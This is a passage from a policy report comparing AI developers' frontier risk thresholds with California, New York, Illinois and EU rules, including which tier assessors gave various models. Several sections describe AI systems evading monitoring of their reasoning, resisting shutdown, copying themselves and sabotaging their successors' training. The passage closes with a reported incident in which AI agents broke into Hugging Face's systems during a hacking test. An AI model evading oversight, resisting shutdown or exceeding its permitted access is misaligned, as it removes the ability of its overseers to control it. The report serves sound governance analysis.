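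New York and Illinois use the same numbers as California. New York's governor signed the state's RAISE Act in December 2025 but complained that it lacked specificity, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). In March she signed amendments that brought it into line with California's law. The amending bill, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), repeats California's definition almost word for word. Illinois enacted its law on July 6. The same law firm's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls the three definitions virtually identical and says the states have in effect created a national standard.

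The gap between California's law and OpenAI's Preparedness Framework is the clearest sign that public authorities might draw the line in a different place from a company. An attack that killed 200 people would be catastrophic under the law but fall well short of the thousands of casualties that OpenAI's framework counts as severe. The law's threshold for financial damage is less than a hundredth of OpenAI's. Part of the gap probably reflects the consequences of each definition, since planning for a danger and reporting on it, as the law requires, is less of a burden for a company than holding back a model, as OpenAI's framework can require. Even so, legislators in three states all chose a different number from OpenAI's.

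None of the three laws sets tiers. They leave each large developer to set and explain its own thresholds, which "may" have several tiers. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* also requires a yearly audit from 2028 by someone with no financial interest in the developer. But the auditor checks whether a company has complied with its own standards, as the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026) explains. The auditor could not require a company with a lax threshold to tighten it.

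| | Seoul statement | EU Code | California, New York and Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main dangers | Chemical and biological weapons; evasion of human oversight | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks; cyberattacks; loss of control; harmful manipulation | Expert-level help with the same four kinds of weapon; cyberattacks and serious crimes without human oversight; evasion of control |
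| Size of harm | "Severe"; no figure | Significant impact on the EU market; no figure | More than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in property damage |
| Who sets the capability tiers | States, with companies and researchers; no agreed tiers so far | Each developer | Each developer |

### What the laws changed at OpenAI

The best evidence that law can bring companies' scales together is OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published on May 28, 2026. It explains how the company meets its obligations under California's law and the EU Code. It covers all four of the Code's systemic risks, whereas OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has no threshold for manipulation and covers loss of control only in part. The new document also uses the American states' scale of harm, more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses.

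OpenAI sets out three numbered tiers for cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control. The loss-of-control tiers combine skill with stealth. At Tier 1, a model can complete complex tasks but falls short of human experts, and it deceives people only in narrow situations where testers have prompted it heavily. At Tier 2, it roughly matches an expert and can reliably evade several methods of detection, including monitoring of its written reasoning. At Tier 3, it outperforms the best experts on most complex projects, and monitoring can no longer rule out that it is evading human control.

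European law changed which risks OpenAI covers. OpenAI removed persuasion from its Preparedness Framework, but a year later it listed harmful manipulation in a public compliance document because European regulators required companies to address it.

The tiers themselves changed much less. Tier 2 for weapons is defined the same way as High in the Preparedness Framework, including the comparison with the tools of 2021, and Tier 3 for cyberattacks uses the ability that led OpenAI to rate Astra Critical. OpenAI calls its loss-of-control tiers exploratory, except those for self-improvement. It describes no tiers for manipulation and argues that monitoring a model after release may work better than testing it beforehand. Under the Code, signatories may not replace tiers with other criteria for any of the four named risks. However, OpenAI's public document is only a summary for the purposes of the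 Code, so the version it gives European officials may contain more.

OpenAI also kept its original scale. OpenAI (2026) describes the Preparedness Framework as the foundation for managing the most serious risks, and the new document acknowledges that the two may define catastrophic risk differently. The company therefore has two sets of levels, much as Anthropic keeps its legal definitions in separate compliance documents. Law has made developers' lists of dangers and the size of harm they cover more alike, which voluntary coordination had not done. As far as the published text shows, it has not yet changed the boundary of any capability tier, because no legislature has specified one.

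### Company employees ask for help

In July 2026, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, which asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools needed to control the pace of automated AI development. The signers included Amodei and Kaplan from Anthropic, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, and Google DeepMind co-founder Shane Legg. They reasoned that AI research might soon speed up beyond anyone's ability to understand or control the results, and that competition keeps any one company or country from slowing down alone.

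These people know unreleased models in detail and have a financial interest in building them, so it matters that they do not expect their employers to solve the problem on their own. But they did not ask governments to define tiers. A government could support the effort they described by paying for research into verification or by helping companies agree on limits of their own. John Schulman, chief scientist of Thinking Machines, added that he would like the companies to start designing such mechanisms voluntarily before the government became involved. Ilya Sutskever, who runs Safe Superintelligence, wrote that the approach would work only internationally and that a bad implementation could make things worse.

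The statement therefore supports public involvement more than it supports any particular scale. It also concerns automated AI research, where the companies' own thresholds are hardest to merge. If governments acted on the request, they would need to decide what to measure before they could pace this research, and a tier would be one way to record that decision.

### Slow procedures

Independent experts spent nine months drafting the safety chapter of the EU Code, with several rounds of comments. In their statement on the final text, published with the Future of Life Institute's copy, the chairs suggested reviewing it regularly, for instance every two years. Anthropic revises its policy far more often. A government tier revised every two years could easily be based on the previous year's models.

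Legal definitions based on computing power already show the problem. The AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The chairs had assumed that the strictest duties would apply to five to fifteen companies, but warned that hundreds of models might exceed that threshold within a few years. The American states chose 10²⁶, which by Kaplan's figures already misses some of the most capable Claude models.

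Governments can answer part of this objection by having a legislature set the number of deaths that society will tolerate, since that number does not depend on the latest model. An agency can then revise the tests and the description of each tier. New York has given its Department of Financial Services broad power to make rules under the RAISE Act. California requires officials to recommend each year, starting by January 2027, whether to update its definition of a frontier model, but only the legislature can make the change. The EU chairs wanted emergency updates that could take effect immediately, but only in rare cases.

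Legislators can also move faster than critics expect when they have a text to copy. Illinois adopted its law little more than nine months after California. But the Illinois legislators copied a definition of harm, which is much easier to transfer than a tested description of what a model must be able to do.

### Thin expertise

The EU chairs said the AI Office was short of staff. They wanted its safety unit to grow to 100 people and the whole team implementing the AI Act to grow to 200. They praised the existing employees but found that constant deadlines left nobody responsible for following developments at the frontier. Lehane makes the related argument that American states should leave highly technical reviews to federal experts with access to classified systems. OpenAI would benefit from dealing with one regulator instead of fifty, but few state agencies could test whether a model can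 help someone create a novel pathogen.

The hiring success of Britain's AI Security Institute suggests that the shortage is partly a matter of choice. The institute has recruited from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, even though it has no regulations to enforce. The chairs credit this to a team that seeks out candidates, sometimes in California, and to faster hiring and pay that is unusually high for government work.

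Governments can also use the law to get information that they would struggle to get by asking. Under the EU Code, a company must send the AI Office a report before putting a model on the market. The report must explain how testers drew out the model's abilities and include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test. Officials can request more. After release, the company must normally give independent evaluators access to the version with the fewest safeguards. An office that received such reports from every major developer, and had staff with time to read them, could compare the developers' tiers in a way that no single company can.

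### Rival definitions

If every government writes its own tiers, developers could face several incompatible scales instead of today's three. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes the state laws in California, New York and Illinois as an emerging patchwork, while other lawyers see them as a common standard. Both descriptions are fair. The states agree on what counts as a catastrophe, but California generally gives a company 15 days to report a critical safety incident, while New York and Illinois give it 72 hours. Only Illinois requires independent audits.

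The differences between the EU Code and the state laws are larger. The Code covers manipulation, which the state laws do not, and describes systemic risk without specifying a number of deaths. Yet OpenAI wrote one document for both jurisdictions, and METR's template also combines the two. Each state also limits duplication by letting officials accept compliance with an equivalent federal standard for reporting incidents. Treaty members could recognize one another's assessments on similar terms.

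A company can use one document for both the EU and California largely because neither has defined the tiers. If the EU set the cyber threshold at eight hours of expert work and California set it at forty, the company would have to use two definitions or follow the stricter one everywhere. Governments would do better to agree on the tiers before writing them into law, since each will find it harder to give up a number that its courts and companies already use.

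Governments would also have to deal with their own interests. The three state laws exclude lawful activity by the federal government from the definition of catastrophic risk, and an international tier with a similar exception might not cover a military's use of the most dangerous models. One advantage governments have over companies is that voters can remove them. But people in Kenya or India cannot vote in American elections, so they would have no more say over a tier written by the US government alone than over one written by OpenAI.

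## Do the companies' thresholds describe the same capabilities?

A shared definition is easiest to write where the companies already mean the same thing in different words. The table below matches their thresholds by the ability they describe, using each company's newest published text. OpenAI's column may become outdated. In August the company said it was rewriting its framework, most of which dates to 2023, now that models are approaching or reaching the Critical thresholds, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

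| Ability | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helping people with basic training make known weapons | Non-novel chemical/biological weapons | Biological and chemical: High | CBRN uplift level 1 |
| Helping to create new weapons | Novel chemical/biological weapons | Biological and chemical: Critical | None |
| Weapons help that could do significant but not severe harm | None | None | CBRN uplift TCL |
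| Scaling up cyberattacks | None | Cybersecurity: High | Cyber uplift level 1 |
| Finding and exploiting unknown flaws in many hardened systems | None | Cybersecurity: Critical | No separate level |
| Assisting AI researchers | None | Self-improvement: High | None |
| Speeding up AI progress | Twice the earlier rate | Self-improvement: Critical, at five times the 2024 rate | ML R&D acceleration level 1, "substantially" faster |
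| Replacing AI researchers | All of the company's research staff | Self-improvement: Critical, with a superhuman research agent | ML R&D automation level 1, any team improving AI |
| Sabotage or escaping control | Misaligned systems in high-stakes settings | Research Categories only | Stealth and situational awareness TCL |
| Manipulating people | None | None | Harmful manipulation level 1 (exploratory) |

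In Google DeepMind's labels, CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, and ML R&D for machine learning research and development. "None" means a company has no threshold for the ability, though it may still address the danger in other ways. Anthropic, for example, has other policies for risks outside its table.

### Known weapons

The thresholds in the top row match most closely. Anthropic's threshold covers AI systems that could significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate degree in science or engineering, to make or obtain and use a chemical or biological weapon with serious potential for catastrophic damage. OpenAI's High threshold covers models that give a "novice" with basic relevant training meaningful help that lets them create a known biological or chemical threat. Google DeepMind's threshold covers models that, in what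 the company calls reference scenarios, help people with low to medium resources enough to add to expected harm on a severe scale.

Anthropic and OpenAI describe the attacker by training, while Google DeepMind describes the attacker by resources. Training and resources often go together, but not always. A model that could coach only a rich group with no biologists might cross Anthropic's and OpenAI's thresholds but not Google DeepMind's. The reverse might be true of a model useful only to a virologist working alone at home.

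The companies even differ slightly on what counts as "basic" training. Anthropic's example would include a physics graduate, whose background OpenAI might not consider relevant. A physicist would need more help than a biologist to grow a pathogen, so a model could reach OpenAI's High threshold in tests with biology graduates but fall short of Anthropic's in tests with physics graduates.

The companies' thresholds also cover different stages of an attack. OpenAI's wording requires only that a person can create the threat, Anthropic's also includes using it, and Google DeepMind's counts harm, which also requires an attack. A model that gives excellent advice on growing a bacterium but poor advice on spreading it could therefore reach OpenAI's threshold first.

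The phrase "expected harm" can be read in two ways. If a model raises the chance of an attack that would kill 10,000 people by one percentage point, it adds 100 expected deaths. Google DeepMind could treat that as severe because the attack would be severe, or as less than severe because 100 deaths is far fewer than 10,000. An official classifying a model under OpenAI's definition would not face this question, because that definition concerns what a novice could create.

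Chemistry gets less attention than its place in the category titles suggests. OpenAI prioritizes biological tests because biological weapons could do more damage, and it uses the results as indicators for the whole category. A model that is unusually good at chemistry but mediocre at biology could therefore look safer than it is. A shared tier could address this by grading chemistry and biology separately.

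### New weapons

Anthropic revised its second weapons threshold in May 2026, and it is now the most detailed of the three companies' weapons definitions. It describes a model that would let a team design, test, produce and spread a new agent from start to finish. The team might have, for example, millions of dollars and recent PhDs from leading international programs, but without the model it would have to recruit one of perhaps a few hundred world-leading specialists.

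A model reaches OpenAI's Critical threshold if it can enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, comparable to a new agent in the class that American health authorities consider most dangerous. It also reaches the threshold if, once connected to laboratory tools and equipment, it can complete the whole engineering or synthesis cycle of a regulated or new biological threat without human intervention.

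The first route is close to Anthropic's threshold, but the two companies assume different users. OpenAI considers an expert who gains a new ability, while Anthropic considers well-trained people who lack a top expert. A model that could help one of those few hundred specialists make something they could not have made alone, but could not replace the specialist, might be Critical for OpenAI and still fall below Anthropic's threshold.

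The thresholds also measure severity differently. Anthropic uses an event at least as bad as COVID-19 as its comparison, while the American class that OpenAI refers to includes anthrax, which is very deadly but does not normally spread between people. A new agent with the same properties would plausibly fit OpenAI's wording but would fit Anthropic's poorly. Chemical weapons would rarely cause harm on the scale of a pandemic, although the title of Anthropic's row includes them.

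Anthropic has no direct counterpart to OpenAI's second route to Critical, OpenAI's highest level. That route includes known agents, so a model that ran a robotic laboratory and produced a regulated pathogen by itself would reach Critical. At Anthropic, the same ability would most naturally belong in the lower row, which covers known weapons. A table that equated Anthropic's second row with Critical would therefore misplace that model, although the two thresholds overlap more than any other pair at this level.

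Google DeepMind has only one weapons level. Its threshold concerns people with low to medium resources, so a model that helped only a well-funded team of specialists might never reach it. A model that can design a new pathogen can probably also help a graduate student with a known one, and would reach the threshold that way. But the framework would then put it at level 1 along with models that can help only with known pathogens, and an official could not tell them apart from the grade.

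### Help compared with what?

For known weapons, OpenAI compares the model against a baseline of unlimited access to the tools of 2021. Google DeepMind's baseline for all its misuse levels is a world without generative AI. Anthropic uses the best AI models of 2023 as its baseline for new weapons and doesn't state one for known weapons.

OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's baselines sound alike, since few people used generative AI in 2021, but they will diverge. OpenAI's is fixed at 2021, while Google DeepMind's excludes only generative AI and does not specify a year. If laboratory equipment becomes cheaper and easier to use, an amateur in Google DeepMind's baseline benefits from it, so less of the result is attributed to the model. An amateur in OpenAI's baseline still works with the tools of 2021.

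Suppose a trial measures how often science graduates complete a set of difficult laboratory tasks. The figures are invented:

| What the graduates could use | Share of tasks completed | Uplift from a new model that brings the share to 48% |
|---|---|---|
| The tools of 2021 | 10% | 38 points |
| Today's tools without generative AI | 14% | 34 points |
| The best AI models of 2023 | 20% | 28 points |
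| The best public AI models today | 45% | 3 points |

OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic would use the first three baselines, and all three would find a large uplift. The gaps between fixed baselines also matter less as models improve, because the uplift grows while the gaps stay the same. A tier defined as "a large improvement" would probably still work despite the disagreement over baselines, but one defined as "at least 30 points" would not, since the 2023 baseline gives only 28. States could resolve the disagreement by choosing one baseline year.

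The same model seems to add almost nothing when the baseline is the latest public model. None of the three companies defines its weapons thresholds this way, but a common baseline would be of little use if a government let developers switch to that one.

A fixed baseline is also hard to reproduce. Many search engines now put AI-generated answers above their results, and nobody can fully restore the internet of 2021 for a control group. Testers would have to agree on a substitute, such as a stored collection of textbooks, papers and web pages that every country's laboratory would use.

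### Cyberattacks

OpenAI defines its cyber threshold by what a model can do to a computer system. A model reaches High if it removes existing bottlenecks to scaling up cyber operations. It could do so by automating either whole operations against "reasonably hardened" targets or the discovery and exploitation of flaws that matter in real operations.

A model can also reach Critical in either of two ways. It qualifies if, with the right tools and no human intervention, it can find unknown flaws of all severity levels in many hardened critical systems and write working exploits for them. It also qualifies if, given only a broad goal, it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on hardened targets from start to finish.

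Google DeepMind has a single threshold, based on expected harm from high-impact attacks. It does not specify how well defended the targets must be, how much of the work the model must do alone or whether the flaws must be new. A model could reach it by helping a skilled human team with each step of an attack on a power grid. OpenAI would have to decide whether that help removed a bottleneck, because neither of its two examples involves a person doing most of the work.

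A model that met OpenAI's Critical definition would almost certainly meet Google DeepMind's too, because it could break into many critical systems on its own. But a model could reach Google DeepMind's level well before it had that ability. If a merged scale used OpenAI's two steps, every model at Google DeepMind's cyber level would need another assessment to determine its step.

Their baselines are further apart in cybersecurity than in biology. Google DeepMind again compares the model with a world without generative AI. OpenAI refers to "existing" bottlenecks and does not specify when they must have existed, although the general criteria for its tracked categories mention tools from 2021. AI already finds many software flaws, so if "existing" means existing today, each new model has fewer bottlenecks left to remove. A very capable model could then do more damage than its predecessors without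 meeting the definition.

When OpenAI announced GPT-6 Astra, it described Critical slightly more loosely than its framework does. It left out the requirement to cover all levels of severity. It also replaced "without human intervention" with "without a person guiding each step", which would allow a person to step in occasionally. This second change hardly matters in a product announcement, but in a treaty it could decide whether a model that needed an engineer's help twice a day was Critical.

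The wording of OpenAI's High threshold for cybersecurity also determines when the company adds safeguards against a model's own misbehavior. Setting the threshold too high would delay those safeguards too. The post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* expresses moderate worry about OpenAI's thresholds, especially those for cybersecurity.

Anthropic has no cyber threshold comparable to either company's. It mentions "weapons development" under automated research, but that row concerns the pace at which large teams make discoveries, and a model could be exceptionally good at breaking into computers without being able to replace a research team. An AI system might also use hacking skills to manipulate the training of its successor, but Anthropic's sabotage threshold would depend on how much people relied on the system and what they let it access. An official could not use either row to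 judge how dangerous Claude would be in the hands of a criminal.

### The speed of AI research

Some of the thresholds for AI that improves AI contain numbers. That should make them easy to compare, but each company counts something different.

OpenAI's High threshold, equivalent to giving each researcher an engineer as an assistant, comes earliest. It measures the labor put into research, while the acceleration thresholds measure the resulting progress. Anthropic warns against treating the two as equivalent, because doubling the inputs does not necessarily double the rate of progress. A laboratory that doubles its number of engineers may still have only one cluster of chips for their experiments.

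Anthropic illustrates normal progress with a year in which computing power triples and algorithms become three times as efficient, for a combined gain of 3 × 3 = 9. If automation doubled the rate of progress, one year would bring two years' worth, a gain of 9 × 9 = 81. Tripling the rate would give 9³ = 729, and five times the rate would give 9⁵ = 59,049.

**Anthropic.** Tripled progress is well past the doubling that the company requires. The new rate must be at least double both the rate Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI and the fastest rate it has seen without such help over at least three generations of models. The threshold is crossed if automation is also plausibly responsible for much of the increase and the trend seems likely to lead to still greater acceleration.

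**OpenAI.** The same progress would not meet the company's Critical indicator, which requires a generational improvement in one-fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024. OpenAI gives the example of completing the step from its o1 model to o3 in four weeks, which implies that the step originally took about 20 weeks. At three times the original pace, it would take almost seven weeks. The company would also have to sustain the fivefold pace for several months.

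It is unclear whether a tripling of the rate of AI progress would meet **Google DeepMind's** threshold. The threshold requires that people have used the model to speed up AI development and that progress is "substantially accelerating from historical rates". Most people would probably call a tripling substantial, but the framework gives no number, and a line at either one and a half or four times the historical rate would fit its wording.

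The result also depends on which earlier rate has to triple. OpenAI compares with 2024, whereas Anthropic uses a longer period from before AI contributed much. If progress was already two-thirds faster than in 2024 and then tripled, it would reach five times the 2024 rate and meet OpenAI's figure too. A shared threshold would need to specify a base period as well as a multiple.

Each company has another test that could change these answers. Anthropic's models also cross its threshold if they could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost. A research agent that outperforms people can cross OpenAI's Critical threshold, whatever the speed of progress. Google DeepMind has a separate threshold for a model that can fully automate the work of any of its teams focused on improving AI, for about the same total cost.

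Suppose a team costs $10 million a year and models could do its work for $40 million. That would be within Anthropic's cost limit but probably above Google DeepMind's. Anthropic's test applies to the whole research staff, though, not one team. Google DeepMind's "any team" could mean at least one team or whichever team someone chooses, and the second is much harder to meet. OpenAI sets no cost limit, so a superhuman agent far too expensive to use widely could be Critical under its framework while falling below both of the other companies' replacement thresholds.

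The same speed-up would also trigger the tests at different times. Anthropic can cross its threshold as soon as it expects the rate of progress to double. Google DeepMind's acceleration threshold requires the speed-up to have happened, and OpenAI's speed indicator requires it to have lasted for months. OpenAI calls that indicator "lagging" and the superhuman agent "leading". If all three companies correctly forecast in January that automation would make progress five times as fast from July, Anthropic might cross its threshold in January, Google DeepMind in the summer and OpenAI near the end of the year.

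The three companies' thresholds agree in one difficult case. If a chip shortage would have slowed progress to a third of its old rate, but AI tools kept it at the old rate, the tools would have tripled the rate of progress. Anthropic clarified in July that this would not count, because the trend might simply continue. Google DeepMind and OpenAI compare progress with a past period, so this would not meet their speed tests either.

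Anthropic acknowledges that its threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize", and revised it in April and July. It also suggests that an earlier or more easily measured threshold might sensibly trigger lighter precautions. OpenAI's High threshold could be a starting point. Anthropic's March 2025 policy had a similar threshold, for automating entry-level research, but the current version has none at that level.

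### Dangers with no clear match

Google DeepMind's manipulation threshold covers models that can systematically and substantially change what people believe and do in certain high-stakes contexts over the course of interactions with the model. The change must result in additional expected harm on a severe scale. The threshold covers manipulation of someone who talks with a chatbot every day, but may not cover manipulation of someone who reads propaganda a model wrote and never uses the model. The EU's definition of harmful manipulation is broader in this respect because it covers attempts to distort the beliefs of large populations.

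OpenAI deals with this danger by restricting what people do with its models. *Updating our Preparedness Framework* mentions limits on using OpenAI's tools for political campaigning or lobbying, and investigations that detect and disrupt influence operations. These measures could stop a campaign even if it used quite a weak model. They do not specify how persuasive a model must be to need stronger safeguards, so OpenAI has no threshold to enter in this row of the table.

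The companies' thresholds match only partly for AI systems that might evade control. Google DeepMind's TCL depends only on the model's abilities. Anthropic's threshold requires only moderate autonomy and skill at subterfuge, but it also depends on how people use the system. A new deployment could therefore move a model across Anthropic's threshold without changing its place on Google DeepMind's scale.

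OpenAI divides the same area into several research categories. One covers a model that can carry out a long series of actions, such as a cyberattack, without human direction. Another covers a model that can survive, copy itself, resist shutdown and acquire resources while committing illegal acts that together cause severe harm. OpenAI plans to make the second a tracked category if a model develops this ability. The category would then presumably need thresholds, which could bring OpenAI's approach closer to those of the other two companies.

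The companies' thresholds also differ on nuclear and radiological weapons, but this gap is smaller. Google DeepMind includes these weapons in the same threshold as biology and chemistry, while OpenAI considers whether a model could enable a radiological threat or significantly speed up access to a nuclear one without anyone noticing. A nuclear bomb requires fissile material that few people can get, so a model's advice may matter less than it does for a pathogen. Drafters could leave nuclear weapons out of a common biology tier without weakening the biological part.

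### Developers outside the three

Applying the table to the other policies in METR's collection tests whether it works beyond the companies that inspired it. Microsoft's policy fits the row for known weapons fairly well, since its High level covers roughly the same ability as OpenAI's. But OpenAI moves up to Critical mainly when the weapon is more dangerous or the model can make it alone, while Microsoft can do so when the person the model helps is less skilled.

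The two companies' Critical levels therefore have no natural order. A model might guide a complete beginner to an old weapon but be unable to help an expert invent a new one, or the reverse. A common scale could avoid this problem by recording separately who gets help and what they can make with it, though it would then be more like a grid than a single ranking.

Meta's framework of February 2025 rates a model High if it gives significant help toward a catastrophic scenario, and Critical if it would uniquely enable somebody to carry the scenario out. Its scenarios include known weapons in the hands of people with low or moderate skill, new biological weapons made by experts, and automated attacks on well-protected company networks. These match several rows in the table. But the word "uniquely" makes the Critical rating depend on what else is available. If a competitor released an equally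 capable model, Meta's might no longer be the only means of carrying out the scenario, although its abilities would be the same.

xAI's risk management framework from August 2025 is harder to place. One of its criteria for deploying a system is that it answers fewer than one in 20 of a set of restricted questions, on subjects such as biological weapons. This mainly measures how well the safeguards work. A brilliant model that refuses 98% of the time would pass, and a weak one that answers everything would fail. In the table, xAI's number belongs next to the safeguards that a tier requires, because it does not establish how much the model could help someone who got past the refusals.

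The Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, a Beijing-based AI safety organization, published the *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* in July 2025. It uses red lines for risks that nobody should accept and yellow lines for early warnings. A model below the yellow line is in a green zone, where routine deployment and monitoring are enough. Between the yellow and red lines, the developer should strengthen safeguards and control deployment. Beyond the red line, the developer should suspend development, deployment or both.

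The Chinese framework's yellow and red lines resemble OpenAI's High and Critical thresholds and have similar consequences, but OpenAI's thresholds depend only on the abilities that make a harm possible. The Chinese framework also considers the setting in which people deploy a model and the source of the threat. The same model could therefore be in the yellow zone inside a sealed laboratory and nearer the red line on the open internet. This approach is closer to how Anthropic treats sabotage. A yellow line is also an early warning, so for some dangers its closest equivalent may be Google DeepMind's alert threshold, which the company sets below a CCL to prompt further scrutiny.

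The Shanghai laboratory's framework sets red lines for familiar dangers: cyberattacks, biological threats, large-scale persuasion and loss of control. On manipulation, Google DeepMind is closer to the Shanghai laboratory than to Anthropic or OpenAI, so the differences between developers do not follow national borders.

### Where redrafting would be enough

For known biological and chemical weapons, redrafting the thresholds would probably be enough to make them match. None of the companies appears to be defending a principle when it includes dispersal, mentions resources instead of training, or chooses 2021 rather than a world without generative AI as its baseline. A common definition could fix the attacker's training, budget and time, specify a collection of reference materials, and cover the whole process from acquiring materials to releasing the agent. The companies would still have to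 agree on how large an improvement is "significant", but they could set that number for one shared trial instead of three different ones.

For new weapons, Anthropic and OpenAI would have to choose whether the threshold is a model that can replace a leading specialist or one that can help an expert go further. They would also have to decide which tier should include a model that can make a known pathogen by itself. These are also mostly drafting problems, because either company could accept both abilities as grounds for the same tier. Google DeepMind would have to add a level. Its framework contains no argument against adding one, and its labels already use the term "level 1", so a higher level would fit the numbering.

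OpenAI and Google DeepMind could write a shared lower tier for cyberattacks if they specified how well defended the targets are and how much work the model does alone. One way to do this is to use hacking challenges that take an expert eight hours, as METR's template for the EU Code does. The upper tier is more contentious because OpenAI's policy is to halt development there, while Google DeepMind expects better defenses to offset some of the danger from stolen models. Anthropic would also have to agree that the scale should cover cyberattacks, and rewording the thresholds can't settle that disagreement.

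The dispute over automated research is substantive because the choice of multiple determines how much progress can happen before anyone has to act. If a regulator needed six months to respond, a year's worth of ordinary progress would happen in that time at double speed, and two and a half years' worth at five times the speed. Drafters could use both numbers, with the lower one as a warning, and they could copy Anthropic's rule that a forecast is enough. But OpenAI would then have to treat as a threshold a capability that its framework now leaves below Critical, and Google DeepMind would have to give up the freedom that the word "substantially" allows.

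The companies also disagree in substance on manipulation, since OpenAI decided not to track persuasion. On loss of control, they would first have to decide whether a model's tier can change when someone gives it more access. If it can, an inspector would need to know what the developer has connected the model to, as well as test it, before assigning a tier.

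## Would different assessors put a model in the same tier?

Shared definitions help only if assessors apply them the same way. A treaty body could hardly rely on a tier if testers in London and Seoul put the same model in different tiers. The companies have graded enough models since May 2025 to give some idea of where assessors are likely to disagree.

| Date | Model | Danger | Company's decision |
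|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Claude Opus 4 | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | ASL-3 safeguards as a precaution; threshold not ruled out |
| July 2025 | ChatGPT Agent | Biological and chemical weapons | High, as a precaution |
| August 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Deep Think | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Alert threshold reached; CCL not confirmed |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Automated AI research | Threshold not crossed |
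| August 7, 2026 | Astra | Cyberattacks | Critical not ruled out |
| September 1, 2026 | Astra | Cyberattacks | Critical |
| September 3, 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | Biological and chemical weapons | High, as a precaution; below Critical |
| September 3, 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | AI self-improvement | Below High |
| November 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | Cyberattacks | Critical |

In about half of these decisions, the company could no longer show that the model lacked the dangerous ability, but had not shown that the model had it.

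### Biology

Three developers ran into this problem within about ten weeks in 2025. On May 22, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with ASL-3 safeguards. It had not determined that the model crossed its weapons threshold, but it could not clearly rule this out, though it had done so for every earlier model. On July 17, OpenAI released ChatGPT Agent, which can carry out tasks with a browser and other tools. The company treated it as High without definitive evidence that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. On August 1, Google DeepMind released Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, which had reached the alert threshold below the weapons CCL. The company added safeguards while it investigated whether the model had reached the CCL itself.

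All three companies strengthened protections without waiting for proof, but an international register would have listed OpenAI's model at the tier, Google DeepMind's below it and Anthropic's as undetermined. The models may account for some of that difference, but much of it came from how each company records doubt. States could remove that part by agreeing that a model moves up a tier once its developer can no longer rule that tier out.

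A year later, OpenAI had the same doubt about a much stronger model. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives results from four tests of practical laboratory knowledge, which the company suspects is one of the main bottlenecks for a novice trying to make a weapon. The card compares each score with an indicative threshold based on how well experts do.

| Test | Indicative threshold for High | Astra's score | Score if refusals count as correct |
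|---|---|---|---|
| Virology problems | 31% | 55.8% | 63.1% |
| Errors in published protocols | 54% | 41.4% | 45.4% |
| Tacit knowledge | 80% | 63.3% | 90.0% |
| Errors in unpublished protocols | 36.4% | 48.4% | 63.5% |

OpenAI relies on the last column because its models refuse some questions that they could answer. This choice changes the result of the tacit-knowledge test, which has 60 questions. Astra's scores on it are equivalent to 38 correct answers and 16 refusals. The model is below the threshold if refusals count as wrong, but above it if they count as right or are left out (38 of 44, or 86%). An assessor who used the raw scores would therefore have found Astra above the threshold on two tests, whereas OpenAI found it above on three.

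The number of tests passed also doesn't determine the grade. OpenAI suspects that two of the three tests Astra passed have become too easy to be informative, and it is considering dropping them. It acknowledges that further studies of people working in real laboratories could change its conclusion. Another panel of experts could look at the same four numbers and ask for those studies before grading the model.

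The scores themselves seem fairly repeatable. OpenAI's virology questions come from SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies catastrophic biological risks and that also tested a pre-release version of Astra. In SecureBio's virology test, Astra scored 57.8%, excluding questions it refused to answer. OpenAI's result is about 60% when calculated the same way. Both figures are nearly twice the threshold, so both teams would have placed Astra above it.

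Assessors who chose different tests might have disagreed on whether Astra was better at biology than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra set a record on SecureBio's virology test, roughly tied with Sol on a test about human pathogens, and scored six points below Sol on a third test.

The boundary of the Critical level is less certain. OpenAI tested whether Astra could predict the results of biological experiments, such as which variants of a viral shell would package successfully. On that task, Astra's predictions had a rank correlation of 0.528 with the real results, below the indicative threshold of 0.600. (A correlation of 1 would mean that Astra had put the variants in exactly the right order.) It fell further short on three newer tests. OpenAI says the thresholds for those three were difficult to choose, and it set them partly by surveying 14 outside experts. If the experts it consulted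 about the viral shell had favored a threshold of 0.5, Astra would have passed that test.

### AI research

In February 2026, Anthropic placed Claude Opus 4.6 below its research threshold but found that ruling the threshold out had become harder and more subjective. METR later thought it plausible that the company's July models had crossed the threshold, while Anthropic thought they had not. Both assessors were well informed and were looking at many of the same facts.

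OpenAI has more formal tests. One uses 41 real bugs from the company's own experiments, each of which took experienced researchers hours or days to fix. Astra solved 78%, below the score OpenAI associates with High. In another test, Astra improved the training of a small language model on a single chip, but OpenAI warns that this does not show that it could design and run the training of a frontier model.

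In September, OpenAI put its best model below the lower of its two thresholds for AI research, and in November, Anthropic declared its own research threshold met. Claude may have sped up Anthropic's work more than Astra had sped up OpenAI's, or the companies may have been grading similar progress differently. Much of the evidence consists of private experiments and records of each company's pace, so an outsider cannot easily tell which explanation is right.

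### How Astra came to be Critical

The best-documented classification so far began soon after an accident in July 2026. AI agents that OpenAI was running through a hacking test called ExploitGym broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Astra was not involved. In response, OpenAI paused work in its research clusters that let frontier models run code or use tools with internet access, then restored it piece by piece under tighter controls.

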